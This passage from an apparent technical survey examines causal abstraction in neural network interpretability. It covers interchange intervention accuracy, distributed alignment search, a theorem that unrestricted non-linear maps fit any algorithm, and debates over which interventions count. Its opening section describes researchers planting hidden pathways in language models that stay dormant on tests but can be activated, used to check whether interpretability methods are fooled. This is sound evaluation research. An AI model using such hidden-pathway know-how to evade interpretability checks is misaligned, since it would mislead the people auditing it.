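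Liu and Chen give a reason to be cautious about distance. They planted hidden pathways in four pretrained language models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, so they don't change the models' answers, but an intervention can activate them. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and choosing between "he" and "she".

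They then tested whether distance from the natural vectors could identify these false successes. Their score is the probability that a measure places a randomly chosen false success farther from the natural vectors than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. Two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and no higher than 0.62 on the other task. Because the pronoun scores were below 0.5, the false successes on that task were usually closer to the natural vectors than the genuine ones were.

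After the swap, their own test forces each later neuron back into its range from natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In the network with r, g and z, the analogous step would hold z at 0, which would return the output from 7 to 2. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its own range and only their combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version did better in most of these cases.

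DAS readily found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways were of a kind the test can detect, they supplied more than half of the decision in 81–100% of DAS's successes. DAS is trained to produce the right outputs, and its objective doesn't favour the network's usual route. In GPT-2, a penalty on unusual activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5%.

The evidence from unmodified models is more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for "is" and "are" when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. These results suggest that such pathways are rare in ordinary use of DAS, at least in the smaller models, but the test would miss many pathways that work only through unusual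 combinations of neuron values.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The general definition of abstraction allows alignment maps other than the rotations that DAS uses. One could use any invertible function φ, replace some coordinates of φ(h) with those from another run, and map the result back into the network with φ⁻¹. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that the test is uninformative if φ is unrestricted.

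Their theorem concerns *input-restricted* abstraction, which requires agreement only for swaps whose values come from runs on actual inputs, including runs that already contain such swaps. Any algorithm is an input-restricted abstraction of any network, for some choice of φ, under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable;
- in every layer, different inputs produce different hidden vectors;
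- in every layer, each possible answer has a hidden vector that makes the later layers produce it;
- the network has room to match the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them;
- the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models. For example, the set of possible texts is countable, and they prove that transformers almost surely represent different inputs differently before training, if one ignores rounding.

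The addition task shows how such a map can exist. Suppose we number the 1,000 inputs and let φ send each input's hidden vector to a code (S, n), where S = a + b and n is the input's number. Any remaining coordinates can be 0. If (1,2,3) is input number 124, its code is (3, 124). Replacing its S with the S from (4,5,6) gives (9, 124). No input has this code, because input 124 has S = 3, so φ⁻¹ can send (9, 124) to any unused hidden vector for which the network outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

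There are 19 · 1,000 = 19,000 codes. The 1,000 that belong to inputs already give the right answers because the network solves the task. Each of the other 18,000 has one required output, and we can choose a hidden vector that produces it. IIA is then 100%, whatever algorithm the network uses. The same construction works for S = b + c. The network needn't compute either sum in that layer, because φ computes it.

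When only the null intervention was allowed, unrelated models could count as abstractions of each other because there was almost nothing to check. Here the test includes a million pairs of inputs, but each new requirement comes with a new free choice in the map φ. Both results are trivial because the researcher has enough freedom to satisfy every condition. Adding inputs helps only if the researcher fixes φ first instead of refitting it each time, because there is no reason to expect a map that merely lists the right vectors for some inputs to work on others.

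The construction also relies on states that no input produces. Since φ is one-to-one, each hidden vector that an input produces already belongs to that input's code, so all 18,000 additional codes must lead to vectors that no input produces. "Input-restricted" describes the swapped values, not the full hidden vector that results.

### Alignments with untrained networks

The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, using invertible neural networks for the non-linear ones. They started with the hierarchical equality task, replacing the shapes with vectors.

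With a non-linear map, IIA was close to its maximum in every layer. With linear maps, it fell substantially in the last of the network's three layers, as in earlier work. Taken alone, that fall might suggest that the network no longer represents the two comparisons separately there. On a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80%.

They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's hidden variable records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with every model. The alignment was perfect even for models with random weights. The largest model started to learn the task around training step 3,000,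 but its IIA under the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start.

These networks don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption, because they fail the task. If the base and the source are the same input, a swap changes nothing under any map, so the network gives its usual answer. A network that fails the task therefore can't reach 100% on a test that includes every input paired with itself. An IIA above the network's ordinary accuracy suggests that the map supplies part of the computation. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes produce such scores too.

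### Replies to the non-linear result

One response is to require that the map work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting. Their learned map had a low IIA when tested on names that were not in the training set. When the training and test sets shared names, the map generalised well to new sentences, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem.

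Another response is to allow only linear maps. Muratore and Mathis (2026) do this in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* because, they argue, a successful alignment establishes less when the maps are non-linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in 2025 that nobody knew of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though researchers had found such representations in small recurrent networks. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear search may miss it.

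Requiring linear maps also doesn't rule out every false alignment, since the diagonal direction in the network with r, g and z is linear. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the variables of interest are stored linearly. Without such a reason, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a higher IIA.

### What a paper should report

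Asiaee's checklist includes the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions, the score and its uncertainty, and any adaptive sampling or selection among candidates. Grant and colleagues add that researchers should report how far interventions push hidden states from the natural ones, and test the interventions in different contexts. Researchers also need to state the family of maps and how they chose a map from it, because of the result on unrestricted maps.

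For the network that outputs a digit, such a report might contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | all ten digits, none excluded |
| Sites | g alone, z alone, both together, and the diagonal direction |
| Family of maps | rotations of (g, z), fitted on the same pairs used for testing |
| Weights | all 100 ordered pairs of digits count equally |
| Result | an IIA of 100% for the diagonal direction and 10% for the other sites |
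| Outside the tested set | for 90 of the 100 pairs, the diagonal swap produces a state that no digit produces; holding z at 0 removes its effect |

Researchers should report how often the algorithm predicts that a swap will change the answer and, if they excluded inputs that the network got wrong, how many they excluded. For a learned map, they should also report its score on inputs that differ from the training inputs in a specified way, such as new names, and the score of the same family of maps on a network with random weights.

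The IIA of 10% for swapping g and z together is enough to reject the claim that the diagonal direction carries the digit, because that swap puts the location in exactly the state the source digit produces, and the output doesn't change. A reader who sees only the IIA of 100% would probably accept the claim.

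## Which interventions should count

Researchers can report every intervention they tested and still have tested the wrong ones. The literature contains at least five views on which interventions a model should have to get right, and a small game from Jørgensen and colleagues helps to compare them.

A player stands on one of six positions. Positions 1, 3 and 5 win a point, and positions 2, 4 and 6 lose one. The low-level model has two variables, the position P and the reward R. The high-level model keeps the reward but replaces the position with the side S, which is left (S = 0) for positions 1 to 3 and right (S = 1) for positions 4 to 6. If nobody intervenes, the player stands on each position equally often, so the chance of winning is 2/3 on the left and 1/3 on the right.

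The game now has two buttons. The left button moves the player to position 1, 2 or 3 at random, and the right button moves her to 4, 5 or 6 at random. The high-level model is exact when either button is pressed and when there is no intervention. Then an update lets the player choose a position. She wants to go left and walks to position 2 because it is nearest. She expects to win two times out of three, but she always loses at position 2.

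### What someone can do or wants to know

One answer is to count only the interventions that the model's user can carry out or cares about. A reason to favour this answer is that an abstraction is supposed to ignore inessential differences, and Beckers and Halpern grant that what is inessential is partly subjective and may depend on the application. For a player with two buttons, the difference between positions 1 and 2 is inessential because she cannot choose between them.

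But what people can do may change while the causal relations stay the same. A list of what the player can do is out of date after the update. A list of what she cares about would have been more useful if she had already wondered about choosing a position. It would have included do(P=1) and do(P=2), which can't both correspond to "go left" because one wins and the other loses. However, nobody can list in advance everything they will want to know.

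### What the state map can describe

She would have found the problem without any foresight if she had used the rule that derives the intervention map from the state map. Setting the position to 2 puts the player on the left and, under the rule, leaves the reward open, so its counterpart is do(S=0). Setting the position to 1 has the same counterpart but gives the opposite reward, so no model of S and R can be a strong abstraction. The rule also determines the list of allowed interventions, so nobody can choose the list to suit the model.

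The rule also doesn't depend on how the model will be used, so it rejects the model even for a player who will only ever have the two buttons. And it can give the wrong result for an intervention that it covers. In the alarm example, it treated preventing the earthquake as doing nothing.

### All interventions

*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) defines abstraction without a set of allowed interventions. A *causal space* consists of a probability distribution for the undisturbed system and, for every group of variables and every way of setting them, the resulting distribution. It has no structural equations. In the paper's version of abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and the two levels must agree under every intervention that sets whole groups.

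Causal spaces address Beckers and Halpern's objection that a small set of allowed interventions can hide real differences between models. Their example was two models, one with an arrow from X₁ to X₂ and one without, that could each be transformed into the other. The two no longer match as causal spaces, because setting X₁ alone is an allowed intervention in both.

Buchholz and colleagues are only partly right that convenient probabilities can no longer hide a difference between models. A causal space records only the distributions that interventions produce. Xia and Bareinboim's two alarm models, one with a link from disaster to alarm and one without, share those distributions, so they are the same causal space.

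"All interventions" also leaves out interventions on part of a group, such as removing one of the two light bulbs, because the definition doesn't constrain them. Interventions in a causal space can set a group to a random value, so one might describe the removal as setting the pair (B₁, B₂) to (0,0) or (0,1) with equal probability. The high-level model then sets N to 0 or 1 with equal probability and correctly predicts that the room is lit three quarters of the time.

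This works because the second bulb is independent of the daylight. Suppose instead that a sensor turns on the second bulb exactly when there is no daylight. Removing the first bulb then leaves the room always lit, while setting the pair at random still leaves it dark a quarter of the time.

Even for whole groups the requirement is demanding. In one of their examples,

Y₁ = 3X₁ + X₂ + U₁, Y₂ = X₂ + U₂,

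and the high-level model keeps X₁ + X₂ and Y₁ + 2Y₂. Buchholz and colleagues call the requirement "quite restrictive" and say that the example depends on all the distributions being Gaussian. The coefficients matter more. Y₁ + 2Y₂ equals 3X₁ + 3X₂ plus noise, so only the sum of the causes affects it, whatever distribution the noise has. If the high-level model kept Y₁ + Y₂ instead, the causes would contribute 3X₁ + 2X₂, and the same total could have different effects.

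### Likely interventions

The weights in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* let a modeller discount interventions that rarely happen. Suppose a modeller had foreseen the update to the game but gave "walk to position 2" a weight of only 0.01 and the buttons the remaining 0.99. The model overstates the chance of winning at position 2 by 2/3, but this adds only 0.01 · 2/3, or about 0.007, to the expected error, so the model looks very accurate.

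After the update, the player goes to position 2 every time and the error is 2/3. She does so partly because she learned from the model that the left side was better, but had no reason from it to prefer one position on that side to another. Weights estimated from past behaviour are least reliable when people gain a new ability or start to act on the model's predictions.

### Interventions needed for a query

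The narrowest answer comes from work on *transportability*, the question of whether a causal conclusion about one population holds in another. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a respiratory therapy tested in city hospitals and then offered in a rural region. The models of the two populations have the same variables, so neither is coarser, but as in abstraction, one map must fit many interventions.

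One approach is to list the relevant interventions, meaning those that are scientifically meaningful or practically feasible, and pair each with the variables whose response matters, for example "give the therapy" with "recovery". A map from one population to another then only has to match the distributions of those variables under the interventions they are paired with. It gives the right answer for anything computed from those distributions, such as the mean or median recovery, but not necessarily for anything else.

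The same map must work for every allowed intervention. Felekis and colleagues show that if each intervention could have its own map, and maps could be random, any model would count as an abstraction of any other, because each map could ignore its input and produce the required distribution.

Allowing a new intervention can add to what has to match. Suppose nobody takes more than 10 mg of a drug, and a map correctly translates city recovery rates into rural ones at every dose up to 10 mg. Adding do(dose = 20 mg) to the allowed interventions requires the map to work at 20 mg too, where nobody has compared the populations. An intervention on recovery itself would add no such requirement, because it replaces the equation that connects recovery to the dose.

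Stating the query means the model only has to do what its user needs. In abstraction, however, the user may state it in coarse terms. "How likely am I to win if I go left?" does not specify whether the player presses the button or walks to position 2. Felekis and colleagues don't face this ambiguity, because an intervention means the same thing in both of their models. To avoid it, the player would have to ask about the button, but she might not think to do so while pressing it is the only way to go left.

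| Interventions that count | Warning for the player |
|---|---|
| those she can carry out | only if she checks the list again after the update |
| those she cares about | yes, if she was already curious about single positions |
| those the state map can describe | yes, before the update |
| all interventions on whole groups | yes, before the update |
| those likely to occur | hardly any, with an expected error of 0.007 |
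| those needed for her query | only if the query mentions the button |

The two criteria that let the modeller detect a problem she didn't foresee also reject a model that was good while she had only the buttons. She can combine them with the criteria that depend on her foresight by claiming that the model is exact for the buttons and stating that it fails for single positions.

### When the prediction decides what counts

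All five answers assume that people can tell when someone has carried out an intervention on the list. Jørgensen and colleagues question this assumption with a dialogue between Omar, who has measured two quantities A and B, and Sofia, who is sure that A causes B. The quantities are correlated, and both average 0. Sofia predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution.

| Attempt | What Omar observes | Sofia's reply |
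|---|---|---|
| 1 | B still varies | he has not set B to 5 |
| 2 | B is always 5 and A is always 1 | he has intervened on A as well |
| 3 | B is always 5 and A has its usual distribution | he has done it right, and her prediction was correct |

Her first reply is fair, but the second makes the test worthless. It in effect turns her prediction into "if you set B to 5 without changing the distribution of A, then B will be 5 and the distribution of A will not have changed". That is true whether A causes B or B causes A.

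A rival who thinks that B causes A could argue the same way. On Omar's original data, the rival's model predicts that A will average 2.5 when Omar sets B to 5. The rival would dismiss the third attempt, arguing that Omar must have interfered with A, and would wait for an attempt in which A averaged 2.5.

### Four requirements that conflict

An *interpretation*, in the terms of Jørgensen and colleagues, is a rule that determines which interventions in a model a real action counts as. Sofia's interpretation is circular, because an action counts as an intervention exactly when its results match the model's prediction for that intervention. One might hope to find a better rule by listing what a reasonable interpretation should do. They propose four requirements:

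- D1: if an action's results match the prediction for an intervention, the action counts as that intervention.
- D2: an action doesn't count as two interventions with different predictions.
- D3: whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are on the list.
- D4: if an action's results show dependencies that the model's causal graph rules out, the action counts as no intervention.

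They prove that any interpretation that meets all four conditions is the circular one, at least for actions that change the distribution of the model's variables.

1. By D4, the results fit the causal graph. Some intervention b therefore predicts exactly these results, although b may have to replace every equation in the model.
2. Add b to the list. By D1, the action counts as b.
3. By D3, the action still counts as d.
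4. By D2, b and d have the same prediction, so the results are also what d predicted.

An action can therefore never both count as an intervention and contradict the prediction for that intervention. In Omar's second attempt, b is do(A=1, B=5). The attempt counts as b under D1, so under D2 it doesn't count as do(B=5) and can't refute Sofia's model.

The second step relies on a particular intervention, whether or not anyone has proposed it. Dropping D3 blocks this step because the rule can then depend on which interventions are actually listed. Jørgensen and colleagues construct such a rule, under which an action counts as any listed intervention whose prediction it matches. If it matches none, it counts as the first intervention, in a fixed order, whose prediction is correct for the variables that intervention sets.

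Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ vary independently in a model, and an action sets both to 0. If the list contains only do(Z₁=0), the action counts as that intervention and refutes the model, which predicted that Z₂ would keep varying. Adding do(Z₁=0, Z₂=0) to the list makes the action count as the new intervention instead, so it no longer refutes the model. Under this rule, a modeller can protect a model from refutation by adding interventions to its list. Jørgensen and colleagues built the rule to show that D3 doesn't follow from the other requirements. They don't expect it to be useful.

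Dropping D4 helps very little. An action can then count as an intervention even if it creates new dependencies, but this can refute only models whose graph leaves some pair of variables unconnected. Sofia's model has only two variables and its graph connects them, so dropping D4 doesn't help refute it.

### Rules under which a model can fail

The more promising rules drop D1, D2 or both.

| Rule | Drops | Omar's second attempt counts as | Sofia's model |
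|---|---|---|---|
| circular | none | do(A=1, B=5) | survives |
| perfect interventions only | D1 | do(A=1, B=5) | survives |
| single-node | D2 | do(A=1), do(B=5) and do(A=1, B=5) | refuted |
| least complex action | D1 and D2 | whichever of these it is the simplest way to carry out | depends on the other actions |

The first non-circular rule counts only *perfect* interventions, which give a variable a value or a distribution that no longer depends on its causes. Any variable that the intervention leaves alone must still depend on its causes or, if it has none, keep its usual distribution. This rule is enough to refute a model of total cholesterol, even if the experimenter doesn't know that LDL exists. In the paper's example, an action that raises average LDL by 1 counts as raising the total by 1. The model predicts that the heart disease score will rise by 0.5, but it rises by 2.

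The rule has a weakness when experimenters fix variables at constants. If Omar fixes A, B can't vary with A, so the rule counts B as cut off from its cause too. As a result, if a model has only two variables and an arrow between them, no experiment that fixes one of them at a constant can refute it. Suppose B really causes A, contrary to Sofia's model. If Omar sets B to 5 and A moves to an average of 2.5, the action counts as an intervention on both variables, so the result doesn't refute her model.

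Randomising B gives a real test of Sofia's model. If Omar makes B vary at random around 5, A varies with it around 2.5. Randomising B now counts as an intervention on A alone, for which her model predicts that B will average 2.5. B averages 5, so her model fails.

The *single-node* rule is stricter on models. An action counts as an intervention on B whenever it gives B the stated value or distribution and this differs from B's usual behaviour, whatever happens to the other variables. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model passes if every available action behaves like an intervention on one of its variables. If some action really changes two variables at once, the model fails for at least one list of interventions, apart from some degenerate cases.

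This makes it easy to refute a correct model. Omar's second attempt counts against Sofia even if A causes B and he disturbed A by accident. The rule can even favour the wrong direction of causation. In another example from the paper, Z₁ is a fair coin, and Z₂ is 1 with probability 0.6 if Z₁ is 1 and 0.4 if it is 0. Each available action changes both variables. The action that sets Z₂ to 1 also raises the probability that Z₁ is 1 to 0.6, which matches a model in which Z₂ causes Z₁. That reversed model passes for all the actions, and the original fails. This happens only if the actions are finely tuned.

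A new action can also refute a model that researchers recovered correctly from earlier experiments, even if the list of interventions stays the same. Suppose A causes B, and raising A by 1 raises B by 0.5 on average. One experiment shifts A and another randomises B, and together they are enough to identify the model. Somebody then finds an action that raises the averages of both A and B by 1. Under either of these two rules, this action counts as the intervention that shifts A, but the model predicts that this intervention raises the average of B by only 0.5.

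The third rule tries to exclude needlessly complicated actions. It counts an action as an intervention only if no simpler action would count as the same intervention under the single-node rule. For example, participants in a study of how smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week affects the heart might also take up hard exercise to compensate. They would have smoked the cigarettes, but not in the simplest way.

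Whether a high-level model passes then depends on how one measures simplicity. In the game with six positions, if a less specific choice is simpler, the simplest way to go left is to land on positions 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and the model passes. If fewer steps are simpler, the simplest way is to go to position 2, which is two steps away while positions 1 and 3 are three steps away, and the model fails. Jørgensen and colleagues add that the measure has to come from outside the model. Counting how many of the model's variables an action changes would bring back the circularity, because that number depends on the model.

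### Consequences for the intervention map

In an appendix on causal abstraction, Jørgensen and colleagues object that the existing definitions rest on intuitions about which models are abstractions of which. They propose asking instead whether moving to the high-level model preserves the ability to predict the effects of actions. They argue that even τ-abstraction can fail to preserve this ability.

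The high-level total-cholesterol model is exact for diets with three times as much LDL as HDL. A diet that raises only LDL matches no low-level intervention on the list, so it can't refute the low-level model. But it changes total cholesterol, so under the single-node rule it counts as an intervention on that variable and refutes the high-level model. The intervention map ω assigns a high-level counterpart to each low-level intervention on the list, but it doesn't prevent other actions from counting as that counterpart.

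One could also require that an action count as a high-level intervention only if it counts as a low-level intervention that ω maps to that high-level one. This repairs the example but does not settle which actions count as the low-level intervention, and a still more detailed model would raise the same question. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that causal abstraction rests on an infinite regress of this kind, and that only an interpretation of actions can stop it.

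Researchers can set hidden values in a neural network directly, but the circularity can return when they choose which operation counts as setting a high-level variable. Distributed alignment search picks the operation that makes the network's outputs best match the algorithm's predictions, much as Sofia chose among Omar's attempts, so researchers can test that choice only on new inputs.

The allowed set, and the actions that carry it out, therefore need a justification that doesn't depend on whether the abstraction passes.

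### The objection from scientific practice

Scientists often revise the model and the list of allowed interventions together. When a result contradicts a trusted theory, they check the apparatus first, often rightly. Jørgensen and colleagues say that a failed prediction doesn't by itself show whether the model or the interpretation is at fault. It is also impossible to change exactly one thing. For example, people who take up smoking also take breaks and carry lighters. Requiring researchers to fix the list once and never revise it would rule out much good work.

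The list of allowed interventions can still be revised after an experiment, as long as the reason for the revision doesn't depend on the result. Suppose a tenant removes a bulb and the room is darker than predicted. The tenant can check whether the ladder blocks the window by putting it up without touching the bulbs and measuring the light. If the light drops, the tenant has a reason to exclude interventions that use that ladder, and the reason would have been just as good if the room had been as bright as predicted. The exclusion then also applies to earlier experiments with the same ladder, including any that seemed to confirm the model. Sofia had no such evidence. Her only sign that Omar had interfered with A was that A had changed, which is also what we would expect if B caused A.

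Sometimes a modeller drops an intervention that failed even though it has no independent fault. This is also legitimate if the modeller claims less for the model and reports the failure.

Established sciences have conventions that settle many such cases in advance, but Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that newer fields do. Their example is making a language model more honest, which developers could do by training it on human ratings or on a written set of principles. No shared convention settles whether these are the same intervention, or which other traits of the model are allowed to change. Researchers testing a causal claim about honesty would have to decide both before they see the results.
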